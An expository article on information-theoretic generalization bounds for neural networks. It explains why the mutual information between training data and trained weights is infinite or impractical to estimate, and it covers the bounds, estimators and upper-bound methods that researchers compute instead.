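# Why the mutual information between training data and a trained network is hard to estimate, and what is computed instead

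## What the mutual information measures and how it bounds the generalization gap

Generalization is a trained model's ability to do about as well on new data as on its training data. A neural network stores what it has learned in weights, which are numbers that a training algorithm adjusts using a dataset. A large network has enough weights to fit its training examples almost perfectly, even if the examples contain no real pattern. Learning theorists try to bound how much worse such a network will do on new examples. Some of them use the mutual information between the dataset and the trained weights, which measures how much the weights reveal about the dataset. Weights that reveal little cannot have adapted much to the dataset's accidental features. Nobody can compute this mutual information for a deep network of realistic size, so researchers compute other quantities instead, most of which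 are derived from one short inequality.

### Learning as a random map

The training dataset S is a list of n examples Z₁, …, Zₙ drawn independently from one unknown distribution. Training turns S into a vector W of d weights. W usually varies between runs on the same data because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. Theorists therefore describe the algorithm by P(W|S), the conditional distribution of the weights given the dataset. In *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, Xu and Raginsky (2017) call this a channel, a term from communications engineering, with the dataset as its input and the weights as its output. If the algorithm is deterministic, P(W|S) puts all its probability on a single weight vector for each dataset.

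A loss function ℓ(w, z) scores the weights w on an example z, and lower is better. The simplest one for classification is the 0-1 loss, equal to 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so that its average is an error rate. The training loss L_S(w) is the average of ℓ(w, Zᵢ) over the n training examples. The population loss L(w) is the expected loss on a fresh example from the same distribution. The generalization gap is the expected difference:

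gap = E[L(W) − L_S(W)]

The expectation is over datasets and the randomness of training, so a bound on the gap holds only on average. Hellström, Durisi and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Bounds*, distinguish such average guarantees from ones that hold with high probability for the given dataset, or for the single network produced by one training run. A practitioner would usually want the single-network guarantee, but can also hold back some test data. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, point out that even one fresh example gives an unbiased estimate of the population loss, and they see the purpose of average bounds as understanding what makes the training and population losses differ.

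A model can have a small generalization gap and still perform poorly, because the expected population loss is the expected training loss plus the gap. An algorithm that ignores its data and always returns the same weights has a gap of exactly zero, even if both losses are high.

### Entropy, divergence and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty about an outcome. For a random variable X with probabilities p(x),

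H(X) = −E[log p(X)]

With natural logarithms, the unit of entropy is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. A fair coin has an entropy of log 2, or 0.69 nats. A variable with k values has an entropy of at most log k, which it reaches when all k are equally likely. Claude Shannon showed that the shortest description of X has an average length within one bit of the entropy.

The KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler) measures how far one distribution P lies from another, Q:

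D(P‖Q) = E_P[log(p(X)/q(X))]

The subscript means that X is drawn from P. In coding terms, the divergence is the average extra length needed to describe outcomes of P with a code built for Q. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. It also depends on the order of P and Q, which Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues illustrate with two dice, one fair and one that lands only on even numbers. If P is the loaded die and Q is the fair one, the divergence is log 2, because every outcome of the loaded die is twice as likely as under the fair one. In the other direction it is infinite, because the fair die can roll a 3 and a code built for the loaded die has no codeword for it. The divergence is infinite whenever an event has positive probability under P and zero probability under Q.

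Mutual information combines the two ideas. It has three equivalent forms:

I(S;W) = H(S) − H(S|W) = D(P(S,W) ‖ P(S)P(W)) = E_S[D(P(W|S) ‖ P(W))]

In the first form, H(S|W) is the uncertainty about the dataset that remains once the weights are known, so I(S;W) is how much seeing the weights reduces uncertainty about the dataset, on average. The second compares the joint distribution of dataset and weights with the distribution they would have if they were independent. The third compares the distribution of weights for a particular dataset with the distribution of weights over all datasets, then averages over datasets. Simeone and Romano (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI*, therefore interpret I(S;W) as the sensitivity of the trained model to its data.

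In the smallest possible case, the dataset is one flip of a fair coin and the weights are one bit. An algorithm that copies the flip has I(S;W) = 0.69 nats, the whole entropy of the data. If it copies the flip incorrectly a quarter of the time, the information drops to 0.13 nats. If it outputs an independent coin flip, the information is zero. Noise in training reduces the information quickly, and much of the later theory uses this fact.

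The third form has a practical drawback, because P(W) is an average over all the datasets that might have turned up and nobody knows it. Any other distribution Q can stand in for it, provided that Q does not depend on the data. As Xu and Raginsky use in their analysis,

E_S[D(P(W|S) ‖ Q)] = I(S;W) + D(P(W)‖Q)

The last term is never negative, so every such reference distribution Q gives an upper bound on the mutual information. The bound is tight when Q is close to P(W).

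### Two rules for handling information

The data processing inequality says that no computation can create information about its source. If someone computes V from the weights W without looking at the dataset again, then

I(S;V) ≤ I(S;W)

Here V might be a rounded copy of the weights, a copy with noise added, or the network's predictions on some fixed inputs. The rule also implies that if an engineer blurs or erases part of the dataset and trains only on the result, the weights cannot contain more information about the original dataset than the altered version does.

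The chain rule splits information into instalments. For a training run that passes through the weights W₁, …, W_T,

I(S; W₁, …, W_T) = Σₜ I(S; Wₜ | W₁, …, Wₜ₋₁)

Each term on the right is the information about the dataset that step t adds, given all the earlier weights. *Generalization Error Bounds for Noisy, Iterative Algorithms* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2018) combines the two rules in a way that most later derivations follow. The final weights are a function of the whole path, so by the data processing inequality they contain no more information about the dataset than the path does. The chain rule then splits the path's information into one term per step, and a single step of a noisy algorithm is simple enough to analyse by hand.

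### The bound

The inequality began as a result about data analysis. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, considered an analyst who chooses which statistic to report after looking at the data. In their example, the analyst uses blood samples from 1,000 people to compute the correlation of each of 2,000 genes with weight loss, and reports the strongest. That correlation will tend to shrink in a replication, because the analyst selected it partly for being large by chance. Russo and Zou proved that the average bias is at most σ√(2I), where σ is the noise scale of each statistic and I is the mutual information between the choice and the realized values of the statistics. If the analyst fixes the choice in advance, I = 0 and there is no bias. For a choice among 2,000 genes, I is at most log 2,000 ≈ 7.6 nats, so the average bias is at most 3.9σ. The bound is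 nearly exact when the analyst picks the largest of many independent Gaussian statistics.

A training algorithm resembles this analyst. It looks at the data and then selects weights, partly because their training loss happened to come out low. Xu and Raginsky carried the argument over to learning, including the case of infinitely many possible weight vectors, and obtained

|gap| ≤ √(2σ²·I(S;W)/n)

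The condition is that the loss be σ-sub-Gaussian for every fixed w. A random variable U has this property if

log E[exp(λ(U − E[U]))] ≤ λ²σ²/2 for every real λ

Informally, the condition means that extreme values of the loss are no more common than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Any loss confined to an interval from a to b satisfies the condition with σ = (b − a)/2, whatever the data, so σ = 1/2 for the 0-1 loss. The cross-entropy loss that most classifiers minimize in training has no upper limit, so a theorist must either clip it or assume the condition holds.

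The proof is short. It rests on an inequality of Donsker and Varadhan, which holds for any two distributions P and Q and any function g with a finite last term:

D(P‖Q) ≥ E_P[g] − log E_Q[exp(g)]

For P, take the true joint distribution of dataset and weights. For Q, take the distribution in which the weights come from a training run on some other, independent dataset. The divergence between them is then I(S;W). For g, take λ(L(w) − L_S(w)), where λ is a free number. Under P, the average of g is λ times the gap. Under Q, the weights are independent of the dataset, so for each fixed w the difference L(w) − L_S(w) is an average of n independent terms with mean zero, and averaging shrinks the sub-Gaussian constant from σ to σ/√n. The last term is therefore at most λ²σ²/(2n), which leaves

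I(S;W) ≥ λ·gap − λ²σ²/(2n)

The right-hand side peaks at λ = n·gap/σ², where it equals n·gap²/(2σ²). Solving for the gap gives the bound.

Xu and Raginsky's version puts the training loss into g and treats it as sub-Gaussian even when both the data and the weights are random. This does not follow from the loss being sub-Gaussian for each fixed w. Bu, Zou and Veeravalli (2019), in *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error*, relay a counterexample in which the loss is w + z, where z is Gaussian and w has a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. Subtracting L(w) first, as above, cancels the w and avoids the problem.

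Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues trace average bounds of this type back to at least 2006 in the PAC-Bayesian literature, a neighbouring field that compares the distribution of trained weights with a reference distribution. They attribute the later popularity of Xu and Raginsky's version partly to its simple proof and partly to the explicit appearance of the mutual information in the bound.

### What the bound demands in numbers

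CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, has n = 50,000 training examples. For the 0-1 loss, σ = 1/2, so the bound becomes √(I(S;W)/100,000).

| Guarantee on the gap | Information allowed | Per training example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 nats | 0.0002 nats |
| 0.1 | 1,000 nats | 0.02 nats |
| 0.5 | 25,000 nats | 0.5 nats |
| 1 (vacuous) | 100,000 nats | 2 nats |

The bound guarantees that test error exceeds training error by no more than ten percentage points on average only if the mutual information between the weights and the dataset is at most 1,000 nats. At 100,000 nats or more, the bound is vacuous, because two error rates cannot differ by more than 1. The bound scales with the square root of the mutual information, so making it ten times smaller requires a hundred times less information.

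These limits are small. A weight stored as a 32-bit number can hold up to 22 nats, so 1,000 nats would fit into 46 weights, and a network may have millions. The limit is even lower for a guarantee about a single run. With the same n, a companion theorem of Xu and Raginsky guarantees a 95% chance of a difference below 0.1 in one run only if I(S;W) is at most about 12 nats.

The threshold of 2 nats per example is sensible. Suppose we replace the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones, and the network memorizes them all. Each label carries log 10 ≈ 2.3 nats, so the weights contain at least 115,000 nats about the dataset and the bound exceeds 1. The true gap is 0.9, because the training error is zero and accuracy on fresh examples is no better than chance.

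### Why deep learning researchers took it up

Mutual information bounds attracted interest in large part because classical theory struggles to explain why networks that can fit random labels also generalize. Classical theory bounds the generalization gap using the richness of the whole class of models that an algorithm could return. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of examples that the class can label in every possible way, and Rademacher complexity measures how well the class can fit random noise. Ordinary networks can fit random labels perfectly, so Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues expect their Rademacher complexity for binary classification to be close to its maximum, which would make the resulting bound trivial. Yet the same architecture generalizes well when trained on the true labels. Any measure that depends only on the architecture, such as parameter count or VC dimension,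 is the same in both cases and so cannot explain the difference. Hellström and colleagues judge that guarantees covering every model in the class at once seem, for now, too strict for deep networks, though they do not rule out that refined versions will work.

In principle, I(S;W) can differ between these cases because it depends on the data distribution, the set of possible weights and the training algorithm. Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026) observe in *The Geometry of Invariant Learning* that the loss function does not appear in the definition but still affects I(S;W) by shaping the training that produces W. Bu and colleagues add that the approach can account for implicit regularization, the tendency of training algorithms to settle on some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. A million-parameter network whose weights contain very little information about its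 training data would get a strong guarantee, and its parameter count would not appear in the bound.

The bound guarantees a small gap when the information is low, but the gap can also be small when the information is high. Bu and colleagues give an example in which the algorithm estimates the mean of a d-dimensional Gaussian by averaging n samples, under squared loss. The average is a deterministic, continuous function of the data, so I(S;W) is infinite. Yet the gap is exactly 2vd/n, where v is the variance of each coordinate, and it vanishes as n grows. Squared loss also violates the sub-Gaussian condition here, so the bound would not apply even if the information were finite. A network could similarly store a full copy of its training set in the last decimal places of its weights, where the changes would be too small to alter any prediction. This would make the information enormous without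 changing the gap. Dependence on the noise in the data, which Russo and Zou call bad information, widens the gap, but I(S;W) counts all other dependence too. For some problems, every accurate learner has to store a lot of information about its training data.

### SGD and SGLD

What I(S;W) is for a real network depends on how the network was trained, and almost all training uses some form of stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At step t the algorithm picks a small batch of training examples, computes the gradient gₜ of their average loss at the current weights, and moves a little way downhill:

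Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − ηₜgₜ

Here ηₜ is the learning rate, or step size. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) adds fresh Gaussian noise at every step:

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − ηₜgₜ + √(2ηₜ/β)·ξₜ

The vector ξₜ has d independent standard Gaussian coordinates, so each weight receives noise of variance 2ηₜ/β, where β is the inverse temperature. Pensia and colleagues instead write the noise variance as a separate parameter and mention a common practice of setting it equal to the learning rate, which corresponds to β = 2. According to *Non-convex learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2017), much of the older mathematical work on such dynamics lowered both the step size and the temperature 1/β during the run.

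The noise can be much larger than the gradient step. With a million weights, a learning rate of 0.01 and β = 10,000, the noise in one step has a length of about 1.4, while a gradient of length 1 moves the weights by only 0.01. The noise partly cancels over many steps because its direction is random each time, but it is still far more than most engineers would want to add.

Theorists like SGLD because its noise limits the information directly and because its long-run behaviour is closely tied to the bound. Xu and Raginsky looked for the algorithm that minimizes training loss plus 1/β times the information, with a reference distribution Q in place of the unknown P(W). The solution is the Gibbs algorithm, which draws w with probability proportional to Q(w)·exp(−β·L_S(w)). For a loss between 0 and 1, its generalization gap is at most β/(2n), so with 50,000 examples and β = 10,000 the gap is at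 most 0.1. Langevin updates with ever smaller steps approach a distribution of this form if the gradient includes a term for Q. But nobody has shown that a deep network reaches this distribution in a practical number of steps, so an analysis of real runs has to follow the updates one at a time.

Plain SGD has no injected noise. If the starting weights and the order of the batches are fixed, each dataset leads to exactly one weight vector. Two datasets that lead to different vectors therefore each produce an outcome that the other rules out. With continuous data, the mutual information between the dataset and the weights is typically infinite.

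## Why the quantity cannot be measured directly for a deep network

The definition of I(S;W) involves P(W|S), the distribution of the weights for one dataset, and P(W), its average over all datasets. For a deep network, researchers have no usable formula for either. They can only run the training program and look at the weights it returns.

### Unknown distributions and costly samples

P(W) depends on the unknown distribution of the data, as *Generalization Bounds via Information Density and Conditional Information Density* (2020) notes, so it cannot be computed directly. P(W|S) depends only on the dataset and the training program, but its density is no easier to compute. The density at a given weight vector sums over every combination of starting weights and example order that leads there, and 50,000 examples can be ordered in about 10^213,000 ways.

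The alternative is to estimate the information from samples. Each sample pairs a fresh dataset with the weights that a full training run produces from it. A million pairs at the size of CIFAR-10 would require a million training runs and 50 billion labelled images, whereas CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images in total. Researchers could instead draw many training sets from one pool of images, but they would then measure how much information the weights contain about which images were selected from that pool, which is a different quantity.

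Each pair is also very large. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the training set has about 154 million, and the weights add millions more. In *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) argue that if every coordinate has a range of size A and the smallest features of the joint density have size a, accurate estimation takes far more than (A/a)^K samples, where K is the total number of coordinates. Even if A/a is only 2, thirty coordinates require over a billion samples. They write that traditional estimators often fail beyond about ten coordinates.

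Bu and colleagues used 5,000 training runs of a logistic regression with only two weights to estimate the information between the weights and a single training example, a problem in five dimensions. They did not estimate the information for the whole dataset, because the dataset's dimension grows with the number of training examples, and they regard consistent estimation as impossible when that number is large.

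### Why the information is often infinite

Even unlimited computing power would not help if the quantity itself is infinite. The earlier example of averaging Gaussian data, with noise added, can be solved by hand. Let the dataset consist of n Gaussian vectors with d coordinates, each of variance s². The algorithm returns their average plus Gaussian noise of variance τ² per coordinate. Given the dataset, only the noise is random, so each coordinate of W has variance τ². Over all datasets the average varies too, and each coordinate of W has variance s²/n + τ². The differential entropy of a Gaussian, which is the continuous counterpart of entropy, is ½ ln(2πev) for variance v. Subtracting the entropy of W given S from the entropy of W leaves

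I(S;W) = (d/2) ln(1 + s²/(nτ²))

As τ falls to zero, the mutual information grows without limit. The generalization gap under squared loss stays at 2ds²/n for every τ, because the noise adds the same amount, dτ², to the training loss and the population loss.

With d = 1,000, n = 50,000 and s = 1, the gap is 0.04. If the noise is as large as the sampling error of the average (τ ≈ 0.0045), the mutual information is 347 nats. With a thousandth of that noise it is 6,908 nats, and with no noise it is infinite. Once the noise is small, each further tenfold reduction adds about 2,300 nats.

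The growth occurs because passing a variable through a one-to-one function leaves its mutual information with any other variable unchanged. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) derives this property from the data processing inequality. Multiplying all the weights by a thousand, for example, does not change their mutual information with the training data. Because mutual information does not depend on scale, data hidden in the last decimal places of the weights count in full.

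Randomness in training does not always make the information finite. Bu and colleagues analyse an algorithm that picks an angle to fit its data. With probability ε it returns the best angle exactly, and otherwise it returns a uniformly random one. Even at ε = 0.05, when 95% of the outputs are random, the information is infinite, because the exact answers still reveal a feature of the dataset with unlimited precision. The generalization gap, however, is only a twentieth of what it would be without the noise. Shuffling the training examples also fails to make the information finite if the starting weights are fixed and the data are continuous. Each dataset then has a finite number of possible orders, which lead to a finite number of possible weight vectors, and another dataset will almost never lead to the same ones.

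On a real computer, both data and weights have finite precision, so the information is finite too, but it can still be far too large for the bound to be useful. Suppose that training with a fixed random seed sends different datasets to different weights. The weights then determine the dataset, so I(S;W) equals H(S), the full entropy of the data. The bound for error rates is vacuous once the information reaches 2 nats per example. The data would stay below that level only if they were no more varied than a uniform choice among seven possible examples. Harutyunyan, Raginsky and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Information-theoretic generalization bounds for black-box learning algorithms* that bounds based on the weights are infinite or trivial for deterministic algorithms and "notoriously hard to estimate" for the rest.

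### What a finite number of runs can certify

Suppose that training is noisy and the information is finite. A researcher might hope to run the training program many times and report, with high confidence, that I(S;W) is at least some number. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that this number cannot be large. Their theorem covers any method that turns N independent samples of a pair (X, Y) into a lower bound on I(X;Y) and that is correct with probability at least 0.99 whatever the distribution. For N ≥ 50, and for any distribution, the method's output is at most

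2 ln N + 5 nats

with probability at least 0.96. The true information may be vastly larger.

The proof relies on rare events that a sample is likely to miss. McAllester and Stratos first prove a simpler version for the KL divergence. Suppose someone knows a distribution P exactly and wants a lower bound on D(P‖Q) from N draws of Q. Now replace Q by a mixture Q′ that draws from P with probability 1/N and from Q otherwise. Q′ gives every event at least 1/N of the probability that P gives it, so D(P‖Q′) is at most ln N. Yet with probability at least 1/4, none of the N draws from Q′ comes from P, and the sample then has the same distribution as a sample from Q. A method that rarely overstates D(P‖Q′) therefore cannot often report more than ln N for D(P‖Q). *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) restates this limit for when only samples of P and Q are available, and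 concludes that the number of samples must grow exponentially with the mutual information.

The mutual information between two discrete variables is never more than the entropy of either, so a valid lower bound on the information is also a valid lower bound on the entropy. (Continuous variables can be made discrete by sorting their values into bins.) A distribution with enormous entropy can be turned into one with much less by keeping the probabilities of its 34N² most likely outcomes and spreading the remaining probability evenly over only 34N² others. The new distribution has at most 68N² outcomes, so its entropy is at most ln(68N²), or about 2 ln N + 4.2. By the birthday paradox calculation, N draws from either distribution will contain a repeat among the rare outcomes less than 2% of the time. Without such a repeat, the samples have the same pattern of coincidences under both distributions.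 A method that makes no assumptions about the distribution can use only that pattern, so it has to give the same answer for both, and that answer must be low enough to be valid for the new distribution.

A million training runs are therefore enough to certify at most about 33 nats of mutual information. On CIFAR-10, the bound guarantees a generalization gap of at most ten percentage points if the mutual information is no more than 1,000 nats. Certifying that a network's weights contain 1,000 nats of information about the training data would take about 10^216 runs.

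### Estimators that work from samples

The theorem does not rule out estimators that come without a guarantee. A classical one, KSG (named after Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger), uses nearest neighbours. For each sample pair, it finds the distance to the k-th closest other pair, then counts how many samples lie within that distance in X alone and in Y alone. If X and Y are independent, a sample that is close in X is usually far in Y, so both counts are large. If they depend strongly on each other, the same samples are close in both, so the counts are small. With N sample pairs, the estimate is roughly ln N minus a term that grows with the counts, so it cannot go much above ln N.

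Nearest-neighbour methods work very well in one or two dimensions. They assume that the density is roughly constant between a point and its nearest neighbour, but in higher dimensions the nearest neighbour is too far away for this to hold. Foresti and colleagues found these methods more accurate than most neural ones on data with up to three dimensions per variable, but on raw images of handwritten digits the distance calculations were too slow to finish.

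Neural estimators were supposed to fix this. The best known is MINE, which Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, built on the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, the same one that proves the bound on the gap. They train a neural network T that takes a pair (x, y) and outputs a number. Each step uses a small batch of true pairs and a second batch with the partners shuffled, so that any dependence disappears. Gradient ascent then increases

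(average of T on true pairs) − ln(average of exp(T) on shuffled pairs)

With exact averages, this is a lower bound on the information for any T. The bound is tight when T equals, up to an additive constant, the log of the ratio of the joint density to the product of the marginal densities. On 20-dimensional Gaussians, MINE was clearly more accurate than the nearest-neighbour estimator.

The estimate is unreliable because rare values dominate the average of the exponential. If the true information is 106 nats, a shuffled pair that looks like a true one turns up only about once in 10^46 tries. Those pairs make up most of the exact average, but no sample will contain one. T can therefore become very large on the true pairs in the sample without any penalty. Belghazi and colleagues had claimed that a moderate number of samples suffices. McAllester and Stratos traced the claim to a mistake in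 the proof, which applied a standard inequality for bounded variables to the exponential of such a variable. The corrected sample size grows exponentially with the range of T. *Neural Estimation of Statistical Divergences* (2021) later supplied error bounds for MINE that also account for the limited size of the network T. Such bounds must assume something about the distributions, or they would contradict the theorem.

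InfoNCE, also called contrastive predictive coding (CPC), trains a network to pick out the true partner of each x from a batch. It is much more stable than MINE, but its estimate cannot exceed the logarithm of the batch size.

McAllester and Stratos proposed the difference-of-entropies estimator (DoE). Mutual information is H(X) − H(X|Y), so they fit one probability model to X alone and another to X given Y, then subtract the second model's average code length from the first's. A model's average code length always overestimates the entropy, but it is an ordinary average without exponentials, and we can estimate it well from samples even when it is large. They compared the methods on 128-dimensional Gaussians with known mutual information, using batches of 128 pairs for 3,000 steps. The figures are in nats.

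| True information | MINE | InfoNCE | DoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.13 | 2.57 | 2.73 | 4.19 |
| 18.41 | 9.38 | 4.82 | 18.38 |
| 106.29 | 34.56 | 4.85 | 104.18 |

InfoNCE's estimate cannot exceed ln 128 = 4.85 nats. The comparison makes every method look better than it would in practice, because McAllester and Stratos tuned each one to come as close as possible to the true value, which would normally be unknown. They also report that MINE was highly unstable at large values, so its estimate of 34.56 nats is not representative.

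DoE is accurate here partly because simple models fit Gaussian data. In general, both of its code lengths are too long by unknown amounts, so their difference can err in either direction. On English–German translation pairs, DoE gave 54.7 bits, and on shuffled pairs, whose true information is zero, it gave −2.6 bits. Applying DoE to a neural network would require a good probability model of millions of weights, plus another that predicts the weights from the whole training set. Each example for fitting those models would require a training run.

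Newer estimators do better on some tests but do not remove the difficulty. Foresti and colleagues compared nearest-neighbour methods, MINE and related methods, and MINDE, which uses diffusion models, networks that learn to remove noise from data. MINDE trains one network to denoise X alone and another to denoise X given Y, then computes the information from the difference between their corrections at all noise levels. No method was best on every test. With 64 dimensions per variable, 100,000 samples and a true value of 128 nats, MINDE estimated about 100 nats for Gaussian variables. Its estimate fell to 50 nats when each coordinate was transformed to be uniform, although this leaves the dependence and the information unchanged.

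Two of their explanations apply directly to trained weights. As the information per coordinate rises, the distribution of X given Y narrows exponentially, and a diffusion model needs more and more data and capacity to represent it. Training with little noise produces such a narrow distribution of weights. Numerical precision also limits the estimate. For two Gaussian variables with correlation ρ, the information is −½ ln(1 − ρ²), and a small error in ρ is multiplied by about e^(2I) in the result. In single-precision arithmetic, the largest value distinguishable from infinity is about 6.6 nats.

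Abdelaleem and colleagues are more optimistic. They found that neural estimators can be reliable if only a few hidden dimensions connect the two variables, however many coordinates each has. In some of their synthetic tests, as few as 256 samples were enough for variables with 500 coordinates. They also designed a procedure that flags an estimate as unreliable if it is unstable across subsamples, a check that earlier estimators lacked.

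A network and its training set probably do not meet that condition. In the Gaussian example, each of the d weights carries independent information about the dataset, so the dependence between W and the dataset has d dimensions. A network that memorizes 50,000 random labels depends on every one of them. The dependence may be simpler in a network that has learned a real pattern, but confirming this requires many training runs. Researchers have had more success with low-dimensional quantities such as a network's predictions on a few examples.

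### Models simple enough for a calculation

For a few special models, a formula can replace sampling. Shwartz-Ziv and Alemi (2019), in *Information in Infinite Ensembles of Infinitely-Wide Neural Networks*, studied networks whose layers have infinitely many units. Such a network behaves during training as if its output were a linear function of its weights, so its whole training path can be calculated. The only randomness is in the starting weights, which are Gaussian. Training minimizes a squared loss by gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size shrinks to zero.

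They compared the distribution of trained weights with that of the starting weights. The starting weights do not depend on the data, so the KL divergence between the two is, on average over datasets, an upper bound on I(S;W). To compute it, they tracked how gradient flow squeezes the cloud of possible weights. For n training examples, training pulls the weights towards a solution along n directions. After training time t, the spread in direction i has shrunk by a factor of exp(−λᵢt), where the rates λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the neural tangent kernel. This is an n × n matrix that compares the gradients of the network's output on pairs of training examples. Squeezing the cloud lowers its entropy by λᵢt nats in each direction, so the divergence contains the term

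t·(λ₁ + … + λₙ)

and tends to infinity with training time. For 50,000 examples and an average eigenvalue of 1, this term reaches 500,000 nats at t = 10, five times the level at which the bound for error rates becomes vacuous. Shwartz-Ziv and Alemi followed some networks to t = 10^10.

Infinitely wide networks can nevertheless generalize well. The divergence becomes large because training removes the influence of the starting weights in the directions that matter for the training data. A network that fits its data exactly satisfies n equations, whether or not it works on new examples. The calculation is therefore a cleaner version of the Gaussian example. It gives the bound throughout training, but the bound does not explain generalization late in training.

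*Entropy and mutual information in models of deep neural networks* (2018) gives a tractable formula, based on results from statistical physics, for another special class of networks with random components. The formula measures the information that a network's internal activations carry about its input, rather than the information in its weights. Even in that setting, the experiments showed no clear relationship between compression and generalization.

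### An upper bound from a reference distribution

McAllester and Stratos's theorem concerns lower bounds that hold without assumptions. A lower bound on I(S;W) can show that the bound on the generalization gap is loose, but guaranteeing generalization requires an upper bound on I(S;W).

Upper bounds are even harder to obtain without assumptions. Suppose any noisy training algorithm is altered so that, on average, once in every 100N runs it skips the noise and returns an exact function of continuous data. The information is now infinite, for the same reason as in the example with the angle, but there is at least a 99% chance that N runs will include no altered run. A method guaranteed to give a correct upper bound for every algorithm would therefore have to return infinity almost every time. To avoid this, researchers have to use some knowledge of the algorithm, which they have for noisy training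 because they chose the noise.

The way to use it is the upper bound from a reference distribution Q. If q is the density of Q, the bound follows from splitting a logarithm:

ln[p(W|S)/q(W)] = ln[p(W|S)/p(W)] + ln[p(W)/q(W)]

Averaged over datasets and training runs, the terms on the right become I(S;W) and D(P(W)‖Q), which is never negative, so

I(S;W) ≤ E[D(P(W|S)‖Q)]

*Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* (2019) and *Information Complexity and Generalization Bounds* (2021) both note that P(W) itself would be the best reference distribution.

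Q must not depend on the training set. If it could, setting Q = P(W|S) would make the right-hand side zero for every algorithm, including one that memorizes everything. A common choice is the distribution of the starting weights, as in the calculation for infinitely wide networks.

Written out, the right-hand side resembles the difference-of-entropies estimator:

E[D(P(W|S)‖Q)] = E[−ln q(W)] − h(W|S)

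Here h(W|S) is the average differential entropy of the weights given the dataset. The first term is the average code length of the trained weights under Q, which a modest number of runs can estimate if −ln q(W) does not vary too much. DoE lacks a guarantee because it must also estimate the second term, and its error there can push the result below the true mutual information. If the noise is known, the second term does not have to be estimated. In the Gaussian example it is (d/2) ln(2πeτ²).

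That example also shows what a poor reference costs. Let Q be a Gaussian whose centre misses the true mean by δ in every coordinate, and give it the best possible width. The upper bound is then

(d/2) ln(1 + (s²/n + δ²)/τ²)

With the earlier numbers and τ ≈ 0.0045, the true information is 347 nats, and a perfectly centred reference distribution gives a bound equal to it. If the centre is off by 0.01 in each coordinate, the bound rises to 973 nats, and if it is off by 0.1, the bound rises to 3,109 nats. A good reference distribution must therefore be centred close to where training will end up, and that centre must be chosen without looking at the data.

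The expectation still averages over datasets, but a practitioner usually has only one, which gives a single sample of the divergence being averaged. PAC-Bayesian bounds avoid this problem by using the divergence for that dataset directly and adding a small term to account for the chance that the dataset is unrepresentative.

The method needs noise because, for deterministic training, the divergence from any reference distribution with a density is infinite. Even with noise, the distribution of the final weights after thousands of steps has no simple form. But the distribution after a single SGLD update, given the current weights, is Gaussian, because the update adds Gaussian noise of known variance to a point the program has just computed.

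## Bounding the information with a Lipschitz constant

Pensia and colleagues used the known noise of each update to bound I(S;W) for a whole training run. Their theorem covers algorithms with steps of the form

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − ηgₜ + ξₜ

where gₜ is a direction computed from the data and ξₜ is fresh Gaussian noise. In this section, σ² is the variance of that noise in each weight, not the sub-Gaussian constant of the loss. For SGLD, σ² = 2η/β.

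The theorem assumes that the direction gₜ is never longer than some constant L, whatever the weights and the data. It also assumes that the rule for selecting each batch does not depend on the current weights, though it may depend on the data. If gₜ is the gradient of the loss, the first assumption holds whenever the loss is Lipschitz with constant L, meaning that moving the weights by a distance r changes the loss on any example by at most Lr.

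### From the final weights to a single step

Together, the data processing inequality and the chain rule bound I(S;W) by a sum with one term for each step of the path W₁, …, W_T. Each term is a difference of two entropies:

I(S; Wₜ | past) = h(Wₜ | past) − h(Wₜ | past, S)

Here "past" means all the earlier weights. If each step uses the full dataset, the dataset and the past determine the gradient, and only the noise is random. The last term is therefore the entropy of the noise, (d/2) ln(2πeσ²). With smaller batches, the same argument works with the sequence of batches in place of S, because the dataset influences the weights only through the batches.

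The other entropy has no formula, but it has a ceiling. Forgetting everything except Wₜ₋₁ can only raise it. The move from Wₜ₋₁ to Wₜ has an expected squared length of at most η²L² + dσ², because the noise is independent of the gradient and has mean zero. Among all distributions with a given expected squared length, the Gaussian with equal variance in every direction has the highest entropy, so

h(Wₜ | past) ≤ (d/2) ln(2πe(η²L² + dσ²)/d)

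Subtracting the noise entropy and adding up the steps gives

I(S;W) ≤ Σₜ (d/2) ln(1 + η²L²/(dσ²)) ≤ Σₜ η²L²/(2σ²)

The second inequality uses ln(1 + x) ≤ x and removes the number of weights from the bound. The logarithmic term is the capacity of a Gaussian channel, the most information that a signal of limited power, here the gradient step, can carry through Gaussian noise. For SGLD, each step adds at most βηL²/4 nats of information.

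The bound also depends on the shape of the noise. If the algorithm instead draws the noise for each gradient uniformly from the unit ball, Pensia and colleagues obtain a bound of d·ln(1 + L) nats per step, which is 2.4 million nats for a million weights and L = 10. If the noise lies on the surface of the ball, or if there is no noise, the bound is infinite.

### A numerical example

Take n = 50,000 training examples, the 0-1 loss, full-batch training with Langevin noise, a learning rate of η = 0.01 and an inverse temperature of β = 50,000. Suppose the Lipschitz constant is L = 10. Each step adds at most 50,000 × 0.01 × 100/4 = 12,500 nats. The bound on the generalization gap is 0.35 after one step, and after eight steps it reaches 1 and is vacuous. With a million weights, the logarithmic form gives 12,346 nats per step, so the bound becomes vacuous at the ninth step instead.

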